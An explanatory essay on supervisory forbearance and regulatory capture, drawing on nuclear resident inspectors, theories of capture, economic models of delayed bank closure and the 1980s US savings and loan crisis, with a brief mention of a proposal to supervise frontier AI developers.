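# Supervisory Forbearance and Capture in Continuous Oversight

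## Ongoing supervision, forbearance and capture defined

Supervision is the continuing oversight of a particular firm by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to respond to it. American banks and nuclear reactors have operated under it for decades. The same officials may deal with one firm for years, reading its internal papers and deciding case by case whether to raise a fault informally with a manager or order the firm to stop. Critics worry mainly about forbearance and regulatory capture. Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to apply a rule or use a power even though the conditions for doing so are met. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own.

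In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision for the companies that train the most capable AI models. He draws his account of how supervision works from banking, but it applies to any industry. He divides supervision into two elements. The first is access, which lets supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. The second is discretion, which lets them choose whether to respond to a problem by offering informal guidance, requiring a change of practice, delaying a product or beginning enforcement.

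### Rules, licences and audits

Rule-writing covers every firm in an industry, in public and in advance, whereas supervision comes afterwards and deals with firms one at a time. Supervisors check that a firm obeys the rules, but bank supervisors also look for "unsafe or unsound practices", as *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017) puts it. A bank can follow every rule and still run itself unsoundly. A review essay in American Affairs, *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, gives the usual reason for wanting officials who can make that judgement: rules are coarse, they tend to respond to the last crisis, and banks profit by complying with a rule's wording while avoiding its purpose.

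Accounts of bank supervision differ on how much of it is judgement and how much is compliance. At an event recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), the historian Sean Vanatta compared two editions of the Federal Reserve's guide to its own functions. The 1954 edition described supervisors correcting unsound management and advising small banks, while the 2021 edition presented their work mainly as checking compliance. Vanatta doubted that the work itself had narrowed as much as the description. His co-author Peter Conti-Brown argued that supervision is distinct from regulation because supervisors have turned discretion into an institution with its own procedures.

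A licence is a single decision that the licensing body makes based on a file the applicant has put together. For an American reactor, licensing and ongoing supervision are easy to tell apart, because the inspection programme starts when the plant gets its operating licence and ends only when the plant shuts permanently.

Audits recur, but the auditor leaves after each one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the largest banks are under continuous supervision, while community banks get a point-in-time examination every 12 to 18 months. Community bank examiners are still supervisors because they have access and discretion, but they lack the two features that make supervision close, which are constant contact with the bank and colleagues who work only on that bank.

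### Resident inspectors and bank teams

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has stationed inspectors at the plants since 1978. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, a site with one or two reactors has two resident inspectors and a site with three reactors has three. The plant's owner must provide them with an office. On an ordinary day, according to the NRC, a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' log, watches a test or a repair, and checks records to see whether the plant has fixed reported faults. Residents also hear safety complaints from plant employees. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting each site at night, on weekends or on holidays, and should keep the timing unpredictable.

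Even so, resident inspectors see little of what goes on. According to the manual, inspections cover only small samples of a plant's activities, which inspectors pick for risk rather than at random. Findings below a threshold of significance go back to the plant's own corrective programme, and inspectors may not keep a running tally of them. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what the plant records about itself and what its staff choose to mention. The residents' share of the work is also growing. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, published in March 2026, describes changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, partly by shrinking visits from regional teams, while keeping two residents at each plant.

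To keep resident inspectors from growing too fond of the plant staff they work beside, the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with those staff and sends each inspector to another site for at least a week of inspection a year. Managers must also assess every inspector's objectivity annually. The agency's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward the plant, so an inspector can fail by being too hostile as well as too friendly. Senior managers ask the plants for feedback on how inspectors behave, which is a sensible check on bullying but also gives the plants a say in their inspectors' standing.

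Banking has no exact equivalent of the resident's office, but supervision of the largest banks comes close. The Federal Reserve's *Approaches to Bank Supervision* describes a team that works on one large bank all year and stays in continuous contact with its management. The bank gives the team a lot of information. The team examines particular activities several times a year, and the bank also goes through "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors look at the same subject across several banks. Horizontal examinations matter for objectivity because a team that knows only one bank has little to compare it with.

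### Patience, forbearance, capture and incompetence

Suppose supervisors find in March that a bank's lending controls are poor and give it until September to fix them. By September the bank has done half the work. The supervisors now have grounds for a formal order but do not issue one until the following summer, after many of the loans have gone bad.

From March to September the supervisors were being patient, because they did not yet have grounds for an order and their wait had a purpose and an end. After September they were forbearing if they knew the bank had missed its deadline and chose not to act. Forbearance can be wise or unwise. An order might have frightened depositors into a run, or the bank might have been a month from finishing. Capital forbearance, in which supervisors let a bank stay open although its owners' capital is below the required level or gone, has been defended on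 similar grounds. If the supervisors never checked in September, or could not tell half-finished controls from working ones, they were incompetent rather than forbearing, because they never chose to let the missed deadline pass. Capture, by contrast, concerns why the supervisors waited or never looked.

Most of the evidence that would distinguish these cases is in the supervisors' own files. The first things to establish are when staff learned of the problem, when the grounds for action arose, and who decided what. A reason recorded at the time, with a date for review, points to patience, while deadlines extended repeatedly without new facts point to forbearance. Incompetence is harder to identify. Bad judgement should produce some errors of harshness as well as leniency, so a record in which every mistake favours the firm needs further explanation. But a staff shortage produces only missed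 problems, which look exactly like leniency from outside.

For capture the best available test comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a persistent or recurring shift in regulation, from serving the public to serving the regulated industry, that comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

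- set out a model of the public interest that could in principle turn out to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step is often manageable in supervision. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes, and a banking or nuclear safety statute usually indicates the supervisor's purpose. Repeated forbearance may satisfy the second step if the statute called for action. It does not satisfy the third, because a firm can gain from a delay, or have every motive to seek one, without having caused it. In the hypothetical case, an investigator would want the bank's emails and meeting notes, evidence of calls to the supervisors' superiors, and some sign that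 the bank's efforts changed the decision.

This standard is demanding. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled which airlines could fly which routes, comes closer to meeting it than any other American case, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept the risk that their test will miss real capture because they think loose accusations are far more common. That risk is fairly serious in close supervision. A firm that is merely pleasant and helpful to its supervisors for ten years may end up with supervisors who see things its way, without having intended anything that an investigator could document. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, and hold it to the same test as every other kind. Wills uses the term more loosely, and counts supervisors who are "too deferential" as captured in a weak form, whatever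 the firm did. The stricter usage is better for assigning blame, but someone designing a supervisory agency has reason to worry about deference whatever its source.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholesale replacement of the policy and agency, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. They suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere. They also distinguish "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened, from the kind earlier writers feared, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. Capture is corrosive when supervisors leave their powers unused at an industry's urging.

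### Theories of capture

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described regulatory agencies as passing through a life cycle. A scandal or reform campaign creates the agency, which in its youth is zealous but inexperienced. Then the public loses interest while the regulated firms stay involved, and the mature agency, which has to live among them, learns to avoid conflict and value good relations. In old age it protects the industry it was set up to control. Carpenter and Moss relate that one inspiration for this account was an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railway commission. The older such a commission gets, Olney wrote, "the more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view". Carpenter and Moss point out that this was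 a prediction by an interested party and proves nothing about what the commission later did. Bernstein's cycle is probably too tidy to be a law of agencies, but its middle stage still recognisably describes how supervisors might soften without being bribed.

The Chicago economist George Stigler explained capture without a story of decline. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) he argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and pay for political influence, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. His critics are more convincing on this point. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so, as the economist Roger Noll objected, anyone who looks for winners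 will find them. Stigler's theory also bears less directly on supervision than its fame suggests. His main examples, truck weight limits and occupational licensing, were mostly laws that state legislatures passed, and they explain little about how an inspector decides whether to write up a problem.

"The Politics of Government Decision Making" (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models a case closer to that inspector's. It has a legislature, an agency and a firm, and only the firm knows at first whether it is efficient. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one can charge more than it needs to and keep an extra profit, *R*. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. It cannot forge evidence, but it can report that it learned nothing, and an efficient firm would spend up to *R* to get it to do so. A favour such as a future job or a good dinner is worth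 less to an official than it costs the firm. If the official receives only a fraction *k* of what the firm spends, he will report honestly only if the legislature's reward for finding that the firm is efficient is at least *k* × *R*.

The legislature can therefore pay the official more for reporting bad news, or it can shrink *R* by writing the firm's contract so that the firm gains less from concealment. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of collusion makes the second option worth taking even though it weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. By the same logic, long acquaintance should make the problem worse, because people who know and trust each other can exchange favours more easily, which raises *k*. The model is about prices and costs rather than safety, and Carpenter and Moss complain that the book-length version has no empirical test. It does show why it is important to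 watch for silence, since an official who suppresses a finding leaves much less of a trace than one who invents something.

### The case for cooperation

All three theories treat friendliness between regulator and firm as a symptom or an opportunity. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, defended it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the broad base, the regulator persuades. If the firm does not respond, the regulator moves up through warnings and penalties to suspending and finally revoking the licence, and moves back down when the firm puts things right. Part of their case is that managers who expect a penalty for every admission stop making admissions and have their lawyers contest whatever the regulator finds unaided. A regulator who gives credit for candour will hear about problems that threats would not have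 revealed. Wills makes the same point about supervision, where a forthcoming firm can earn lighter oversight.

The argument depends on the regulator actually moving up the pyramid when a firm fails to respond. Leniency at the base is given in exchange for candour and repairs, and a regulator who never escalates is giving it away for nothing. A practical way to tell cooperation from the forbearance that resembles it is therefore to look at what the regulator did the last time a firm failed to respond. Officials disagree about where the emphasis belongs. At the Brookings event, Conti-Brown recalled a dispute between Senator Elizabeth Warren and William Dudley, then head of the New York Fed. Warren wanted bank supervisors to act as police on the beat, while Dudley compared them to fire wardens, who put the fire out first and ask how it started later.

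Ayres and Braithwaite saw a difficulty in their own position. Repeated contact between the same people, with some freedom in how they treat each other, encourages both cooperation and capture. Rotating staff or limiting their discretion therefore guards against capture but also damages cooperation. For decades the NRC has been adjusting how long resident inspectors may stay at one plant. In 1997, when the limit was five years, the NRC (1997) reported that it seemed to have helped keep residents objective. The agency was already planning to try seven years, citing the need to balance objectivity against experience. The limit was seven years in 2022, and the current manual allows ten. A resident in the ninth year at a plant knows which pumps give trouble and which managers give straight answers, but has also come to depend on those managers for information.

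## Why a supervisor puts off acting

Supervisors can put off acting even if they neither like the firm they watch nor hope for anything from it. When a bank is failing, its owners usually do better if it stays open, and the official who could close it may too, while somebody else bears the cost. Economists have analyzed this mainly for banks and thrifts, the savings and loan associations and savings banks that traditionally took deposits and made home mortgages.

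### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. A government insurer guarantees the deposits, so closing the thrift now would cost the insurer 5 and leave the owners with nothing. If the supervisor leaves it open, the managers will put everything into a project that pays 120 with probability 0.3 and 70 with probability 0.7.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
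|---|---|---|---|
| Closed now | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Left open, project succeeds (0.3) | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Left open, project fails (0.7) | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Left open, on average | 85 | 6 | 21 |

The project loses money on average, turning 95 into an expected 85. The owners want it anyway, because they keep 20 if it succeeds and have nothing more to lose if it fails. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The insurer pays for both the owners' expected gain of 6 and the project's expected loss of 10, so its own expected loss rises from 5 to 21. Depositors have no reason to stop the project by withdrawing their money, because the insurer will pay them either way.

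Owners with enough of their own money at stake would turn the gamble down. If the thrift had assets of 115, its owners would have 15 of their own in it, and the same gamble, scaled up, would leave them with 13.6 on average.

*The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One* (Garcia, 1988) explains why safe lending is unlikely to rescue an insolvent thrift. The thrift's deposits, on which it pays interest, exceed the assets on which it earns a return. To make any profit, its return on assets must exceed the rate it pays depositors multiplied by the ratio of liabilities to assets. If the thrift in the example pays 8 percent, it must earn more than 8.4 percent to stop the shortfall from growing, and 13.7 percent to eliminate it within a year, even with no running costs.

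The example is simplified. A real supervisor could keep the thrift open but forbid new lending, and closure has costs that the table ignores. Some managers of a failing thrift would also rather draw a salary for another two years than gamble with the firm. Evidence on how many gamble is mixed. Garcia found that insolvent American thrifts in the mid-1980s held more commercial and land development loans than average, but those loans may have caused the insolvency rather than followed from it. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?* (Kane and Yu, 1994) describes a 1992 study in which Benston and Carhill argued that many troubled thrifts chose not to take excessive risks. Even if only a minority gamble, an insurer with hundreds of insolvent thrifts on its books can still lose heavily.

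### The supervisor's own accounts

A supervisor who closes the thrift is sure to have a failure on his record, with a loss of 5 that newspapers can report. If he waits, there is a 0.3 chance that nobody ever learns the thrift was in trouble and a 0.7 chance of a loss of 30, but he may have left by the time that loss occurs. If the chance that he has left is one half, the probability of a failure on his watch is 0.35. Waiting is therefore better for him unless people would blame him almost three times as much for losing 30 as for losing 5.

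Blame presumably grows with the size of the loss. If it grew in exact proportion, this supervisor would close the thrift unless his chance of still being in the job fell below about 24 percent. But outsiders can easily see a closure and the angry owners, who insist that the thrift would have recovered and whom nobody can prove wrong. To blame him for a delay, outsiders have to work out what he knew and when.

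The economist Edward Kane treated forbearance as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent decides on behalf of a principal who cannot watch him closely. In the American thrift industry, the principal was the taxpayer, and the agents were Congress and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrift deposits. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, accused both agents of taking too much discretion and using it short-sightedly. He thought the FSLIC should demand and enforce the conditions that a prudent private guarantor would write into its contracts.

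In Kane's view, the supervisor is gambling too, with the taxpayer's money and his own reputation. Kane and Yu add that lenient accounting rules made this easier. Under those rules, the FSLIC did not have to record the losses building up against its fund, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. In the worked example, the insurer records a loss of 5 immediately if the thrift is closed, but records nothing if it stays open, even though the expected loss is then 21.

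Kane's account fits officials who know about an insolvency and would rather keep it from becoming public. It is hard to prove, because an official whose reputation gains from a delay may have had other reasons for it. The private guarantor is also an imperfect standard, because it would have no reason to care about borrowers who lose their lender or about panic at other banks. A public insurer should care about both.

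### Two models of delay

Boot and Thakor model a supervisor's concern for his reputation in "Self-Interested Bank Regulation" (1993). A bank with fully insured deposits chooses how much risk to take in each of two periods. The supervisor can check the first choice and demand a safer one. Later he decides how far the bank's capital may fall before he closes it. Society is best served if he closes it when capital is so low that the owners would take a gamble that loses money on average. But he also wants people to think he is good at monitoring, and they cannot observe his ability directly. Boot and Thakor show that this leads him to close banks later than he should. Banks expect the delay and take more risk in the first period, which adds to the trouble he is trying to hide.

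A hypothetical example shows how concern for reputation can delay a closure. Suppose half of all supervisors are able, and that a bank gets into trouble 20 percent of the time under an able supervisor and 50 percent of the time under a poor one. If the public sees a closure, it should lower its estimate that the supervisor is able from 50 percent to 29 percent. If it sees no closure, it should raise the estimate to 62 percent. A supervisor whose bank is in trouble can therefore get the higher estimate for a while by not closing it. If the public understood this, it would give him less credit for having no closures, but a closure would still count against him.

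Boot and Thakor returned to the subject in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014). By then regulators had more tools for dealing with distressed banks, and Boot and Thakor thought this made it more complicated to keep the conflict between regulator and taxpayer small. That seems right, since each remedy short of closure also gives the regulator a defensible way to postpone closure.

The supervisor in Mailath and Mester (1994), *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, weighs the cost of closing a bank, including the lending services that society loses, against the risks the bank will take if he leaves it open. He need not care about his reputation. The lecture notes *Economics of Banking* (2023) give a simplified version with two rounds. In each round, the bank invests in either a safe project or a risky one that is worse on average. After the first choice, but before the result, the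 supervisor sees which project the bank chose and decides whether to close the bank. He wants only to minimise the total of payments to depositors and closure costs.

Suppose the bank invests 100 in each round. The safe project earns 5 percent. The risky one earns 20 percent with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses everything. Suppose also that closure costs 42. If the bank gambled on the risky project in the first round, it would gamble again in the second. The supervisor would therefore close it, because leaving it open would cost him 73 on average, against 72 for closing it. If the bank chose the safe project first, he would leave it open. So the bank chooses the safe project in the first round and gambles only in the second, when he can no longer punish it. His expected cost is 41.

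If closure costs 50 instead, closing a bank that has gambled costs 80 in total and leaving it open costs 77, so the supervisor leaves it open. The bank anticipates this and gambles in both rounds. A modest rise in the cost of closure has nearly doubled the expected loss, even though the supervisor is honest, well informed and makes the right decision each time on the figures he has. These closure costs are unrealistically high because a failed project pays nothing in this version. The pattern also does not always hold. If closure costs only 30, the supervisor closes the bank whatever it does, and the bank gambles once. Mailath and Mester likewise find that the supervisor's best policy is not simply to close every insolvent bank and leave every solvent one open.

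The two models imply different remedies. If reputation causes the delay, it would help to have someone else judge when a bank has failed, or to reward supervisors for finding trouble early. Neither would do much in Mailath and Mester's model, where closure has to be cheaper or the supervisor has to be bound in advance to act.

### When waiting is right

Sometimes the supervisor should wait, because closure has costs that the table left out, such as legal fees and the harm to borrowers who have to find a new lender. If these costs are *c* for the thrift with assets of 95, closing it now leaves society with 95 − *c*. Waiting leaves 85 − 0.7*c*, because closure then follows only if the project fails. Waiting is therefore better if *c* is greater than about 33. Costs that high are hard to believe for a small thrift, but quite possible for a large bank whose failure would bring down others. *Economics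 of Banking* derives a similar rule from a model by the economist Rafael Repullo, and points out that the answer also depends on who decides. An insurer that bore all of *c* but ignored the owners' gains would wait only if *c* was greater than about 53, so it would close some banks that society should keep.

Waiting may also bring information. Suppose the thrift's assets would fetch 95 today, but a lawsuit that ends in three months will show them to be worth either 105 or 85, with equal probability. Closure costs 8 on top of any shortfall. Closing today costs the insurer 13. Waiting costs it nothing half the time and 23 the other half, or 11.5 on average. Waiting costs less because the insurer avoids closing a thrift that turns out to be sound. The advantage is small, and it disappears if the assets lose more than 3 during the three months. A supervisor who waits for news therefore has to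 stop the thrift from taking new risks in the meantime.

This argument depends on closure being hard to reverse. Kasa and Spiegel (2008), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, distinguish it from Kane's explanation, which they label malfeasance, and from Boot and Thakor's. In practice, one official may have all three reasons for waiting. Garcia thought letting insolvent thrifts stay open was the regulators' worst mistake, but accepted that waiting had looked reasonable in 1982, when officials expected interest rates to fall. Lower rates would cut the thrifts' costs and raise the value of their old mortgages.

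A supervisor also has reason to be lenient when a shock hits every bank, because one bank's insolvency then reveals little about how well its managers ran it. Kasa and Spiegel show that a supervisor who closes banks for doing worse than their peers, rather than for falling below a fixed standard, can keep managers careful at less cost to taxpayers. Under this rule, the supervisor is deliberately lenient in bad times. Kasa and Spiegel also found that American bank closures from 1992 to 1997 depended on the average condition of banks as well as on each bank's own. That fits their rule, but it would also fit supervisors who were afraid to close banks when many were in trouble.

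Fear of contagion is the reason officials are most likely to give in public. Closing a bank can cause losses at the firms that lent to it. It may also lead depositors to doubt other banks that the same supervisor had approved, in which case keeping quiet about a weak bank protects the public as well as the supervisor's reputation. Schilling's *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* models a subtler danger, that depositors who know the regulator will step in after fewer withdrawals may run sooner to get out first. This matters where many deposits are uninsured, but it does little to excuse delay at a thrift like the one in the example, whose depositors are safe whatever happens.

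Delay is right if closure would do serious harm that waiting has a fair chance of avoiding, or if the supervisor expects particular news by a particular date that could change his decision. In either case he must be able to limit the firm's risks while he waits and be ready to close it if things go badly. Supervisors probably fail most often on the last condition. If a supervisor says he is waiting for interest rates to fall, then finds a new reason to wait once they have fallen, he was never really waiting for information. Kane and Yu also argue that giving failing thrifts new freedom to take risks called for tighter supervision, so an official who relaxes his oversight while he waits is doing the opposite of what he should.

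### Why promises of strictness fail

Supervisors who have let one firm off often say they will be strict next time. In the two-round game with closure at 50, suppose the supervisor announces that he will close any bank that gambles in the first round. If the bank believed him, it would start safely, and his expected cost would drop from 77 to about 44. But once the bank has gambled, it is too late to deter it, and carrying out the threat would cost him 80, while abandoning it would cost 77. He would therefore abandon it, and the bank doesn't believe him because it can work this out in advance.

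Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce beforehand is not the one the supervisor will want to carry out later. The problem is worse in a crisis. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* argues that enforcement hurts the regulator as well as the bank, and that regulators will find a way to keep an institution alive if the immediate damage from its failure looks too great. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that healthy banks can buy failed ones when only a few fail, but the regulator finds it best to bail some out when many fail together. Each bank therefore has a reason to take the same risks as its rivals, which makes many failures at once more likely.

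A supervisor who watches many firms does have one reason to keep his word, because being harsh with the first may deter the rest. This works only if the other firms see what he did and why, and if he stays long enough to benefit. Confidential supervision hides his actions from other firms, and staff turnover makes him less likely to stay. Legislators can instead take the choice away from him with a mandatory trigger, a measured threshold at which he must act, though they may be tempted to relax the law in a crisis.

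## Insolvent savings and loans left open, 1980–1989

In the 1970s, American thrifts funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to bring down inflation, and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills rose to a peak of 16.30 percent in May 1981. Thrifts had to pay savers more while their old mortgages kept earning the same rates. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, reports that thrifts made $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent in two years. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent by that measure.

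The Federal Home Loan Bank Board chartered and regulated federal thrifts, and it also ran the FSLIC, which would have to pay if they closed. A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The FSLIC had reserves of $6.3 billion, and neither Congress nor the White House was offering the rest. Many officials also thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Board responded by changing how much capital it required and what it counted as capital.

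### Less capital required, more things counted

Before November 1980, a thrift needed net worth (capital as the Board measured it) equal to 5 percent of its insured deposits. The Board cut the requirement to 4 percent that month and to 3 percent in January 1982. Older rules that the Board kept made the effective requirement even lower. One gave a new thrift 20 years to meet the full requirement, so at first it needed only about 0.15 percent. According to the FDIC, someone who started a federal thrift with the minimum $2 million could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

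The other rule applied the percentage to a thrift's average deposits over five years, so the faster a thrift grew, the less capital it needed for each dollar of current deposits. For example, a thrift that held $100 million of deposits for four years and $300 million in the fifth would have averaged $140 million. It would have needed $4.2 million of capital, or 1.4 percent of its current deposits.

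The Board also let thrifts count more things as capital. From September 1981, a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years. If it sold a $100,000 loan for $80,000, it could report a loss of $2,000 in the first year and list the remaining $18,000 as an asset. From the same month, troubled thrifts could issue certificates to the FSLIC, which already insured their deposits, and count the certificates as net worth. The FSLIC usually paid for them with its own promissory notes. In late 1982 the Board began to count increases in the appraised value of a thrift's own premises as capital.

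Goodwill raised reported capital more than any of these did. When one firm buys another for more than the value of its net assets, the buyer records the excess as an asset called goodwill. In a typical case described by the FDIC, a healthy thrift takes over a failed one that has a single $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent and owes depositors $100,000. At market interest rates the mortgage is worth only $80,000, so the buyer is $20,000 short even if it pays nothing for the firm. It records the $20,000 as goodwill, which makes its accounts balance.

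The buyer's reported profits then improve too. The borrower still owes the full $100,000, so the buyer adds the $20,000 discount back to its income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years, or $2,000 a year if spread evenly. The buyer must also write off the goodwill as an expense. Until 1982 the Board made thrifts do this over ten years as well, so the two entries cancelled out. From July 1982 the Board allowed up to 40 years, which cut the annual expense to $500. The buyer could now report an extra $1,500 a year for ten years, or $15,000 in all, but the goodwill expense would then lower its profits by $500 a year for the following thirty. Timothy Ryan, who later headed the agency that replaced the Board as thrift regulator, told Congress that thrifts could "literally 'manufacture' earnings and capital" by buying other thrifts.

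The 40-year limit came from ordinary American accounting standards, which the Board adopted wherever they were looser than its own rules. The Board wanted healthy thrifts to take over failed ones without the FSLIC having to cover the whole shortfall, and many did. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67 percent of the industry's capital under the Board's rules.

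### What the accounts did to enforcement

The Board used the same measure of capital to decide when it could act against a thrift, so counting goodwill and deferred losses as capital made it harder for the Board to act. The table compares the number and total assets of thrifts that were insolvent under the Board's rules with those that were insolvent under two stricter measures, tangible capital and market value. The market-value figures are estimates by Kane and Yu, and the other figures come from the FDIC.

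| End of year | Insolvent under the Board's rules | Insolvent on tangible capital | Insolvent at market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 71 ($14.8 billion) | 695 ($360.2 billion) | no estimate |
| 1986 | 225 ($68.1 billion) | 672 ($343.1 billion) | 1,194 ($698.1 billion) |
| 1988 | 250 ($80.8 billion) | 508 ($297.3 billion) | 705 ($503.9 billion) |

The Board's own accounts showed 71 insolvent thrifts in 1984, about one in ten of those with no tangible capital left. The Board could not have afforded to close even those 71, because the FSLIC's reserves had shrunk to $5.6 billion.

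The Board did not close insolvent thrifts because it lacked the money, but it could have stopped them from growing at almost no cost to the insurer. The industry's assets rose by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial and savings banks. The Board first restricted growth after Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, failed in March 1984. Empire had grown from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years. Under the new rule, a thrift short of capital could grow only by the interest it credited to existing deposits. A thrift that met its capital requirement, which it could do by counting goodwill as capital, could grow by 25 percent a year without asking permission.

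Fast growth also made a thrift's profits look better than they were. The FDIC describes a developer who wants $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest with a 4 percent fee. The thrift lends him $1.28 million and pays itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. He cannot miss a payment for two years, whether or not he builds anything, and the thrift books the fee as income immediately. As long as it keeps making new loans like this, the fees can hide losses on the old ones. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees made up nearly all of net income in 1983 and 1984.

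An examiner who suspected such a loan was bad could do little about it. Until 1987, thrift examiners had no authority to classify loans by how likely borrowers were to repay, or to make thrifts set money aside promptly for losses. The Board had written many of these rules itself and could change them. It began tightening its capital and accounting standards in late 1984, too late to undo the losses on existing loans.

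### Examiners in Washington, supervisors in the regions

Even with better accounts, supervision would have been awkwardly organised. Congress had created twelve regional Home Loan Banks in 1932 to lend to thrifts cheaply, and each Bank was owned by the thrifts in its region. The Board made each Bank's president the principal supervisor of those same thrifts, so the person who decided whether to discipline a thrift ran a company that thrifts owned.

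The examiners who inspected the thrifts worked for the Board in Washington. Their reports went through several layers of review before reaching the regional supervisors, by which time the figures were sometimes months old. Supervisors often did not follow up on the examiners' recommendations, and in practice the regional presidents answered to nobody. The FDIC concludes that no agency had a single, direct line of responsibility for a troubled thrift. Examiners suspected the supervisors of being overpaid friends of the industry, and supervisors saw the examiners as "low paid, heavy drinking specialists in trivial details".

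The examiners were poorly paid. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, against $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired the experienced ones away. The Board was also short of lawyers. Until 1984 it generally had five working on enforcement, so it avoided cases that a thrift might fight, settled for weaker orders and brought only its strongest cases. It generally avoided alleging unsafe and unsound practices because it had few precedents to rely on, which kept it from setting more.

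This arrangement seems prone to capture, but it would probably have worked badly even if the thrifts had never tried to influence anyone. Before 1980, thrifts mostly made home loans and seldom failed, so a small staff that checked compliance with the rules was adequate. The most direct evidence of industry influence comes from a lobbyist for the U.S. League of Savings Institutions, who wrote that when the League helped draft the supervisory law, "we probably gave the business too much protection against unwarranted supervisory action". His admission helps meet the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires deliberate action by the industry. However, it concerns the law and does not explain why supervisors let any particular thrift stay open.

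In 1985 the Board moved its examiners into the regional Banks. The move freed them from federal limits on pay and staffing and put them in the same organizations as the supervisors who used their reports. It also made them employees of institutions that the thrifts owned. The Board evidently accepted this to get more and better examiners, an understandable choice given how few it had.

### Falling rates and bad property loans

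Interest rates did fall, as the Board had hoped. By August 1982 Treasury bill yields were back below 10 percent, and in 1983 many ordinary thrifts returned to profit. But the bet had always been uneven, as Thomson (1993) points out in *The Cost of Buying Time*, because a thrift gains less from a fall in rates than it loses from an equal rise. Borrowers keep their old low-rate mortgages when rates rise and refinance when rates fall.

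At the end of 1983, insolvent thrifts still held 35 percent of the industry's assets on the tangible measure. They were free to grow, and the 1980 and 1982 laws had given thrifts new powers, such as lending developers the full appraised value of a project. Mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Thomson reports that the thrifts that failed later in the decade had more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985. By 1987, bad assets, especially property in the Southwest, accounted for nearly all of the industry's remaining trouble. The rescue the Board had been waiting for had arrived, but many thrifts were in deeper trouble than before. Some had been gambling for resurrection, and others had entered a business they did not understand. Fraud got most of the press coverage but accounted for only about 10 percent of the cost of dealing with failed thrifts.

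Insolvent thrifts also hurt sound ones by offering high interest rates to attract the deposits they needed to stay open. In Texas, where the problem was worst, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts had to pay depositors an estimated half a percentage point more than institutions elsewhere. Some thrifts that might have survived with normal costs therefore became insolvent.

### Why the cost of delay is less than $135 billion

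The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. The total is $135 billion more than the $25 billion estimate for early 1983, but factors other than delay explain much of the difference.

Inflation and interest explain some of the gap between $25 billion and $160 billion. At 9 percent interest, $25 billion in early 1983 would have grown to about $46 billion by early 1990. The $160 billion also includes losses at thrifts that were solvent in 1982 and at some of the nearly 500 that regulators chartered between 1980 and 1986. Some of these thrifts would have failed in the property slump even if the Board had promptly closed all 415 insolvent ones. Forbearance added to their losses by raising the interest rates they paid on deposits, but new lending powers and weak supervision also caused losses.

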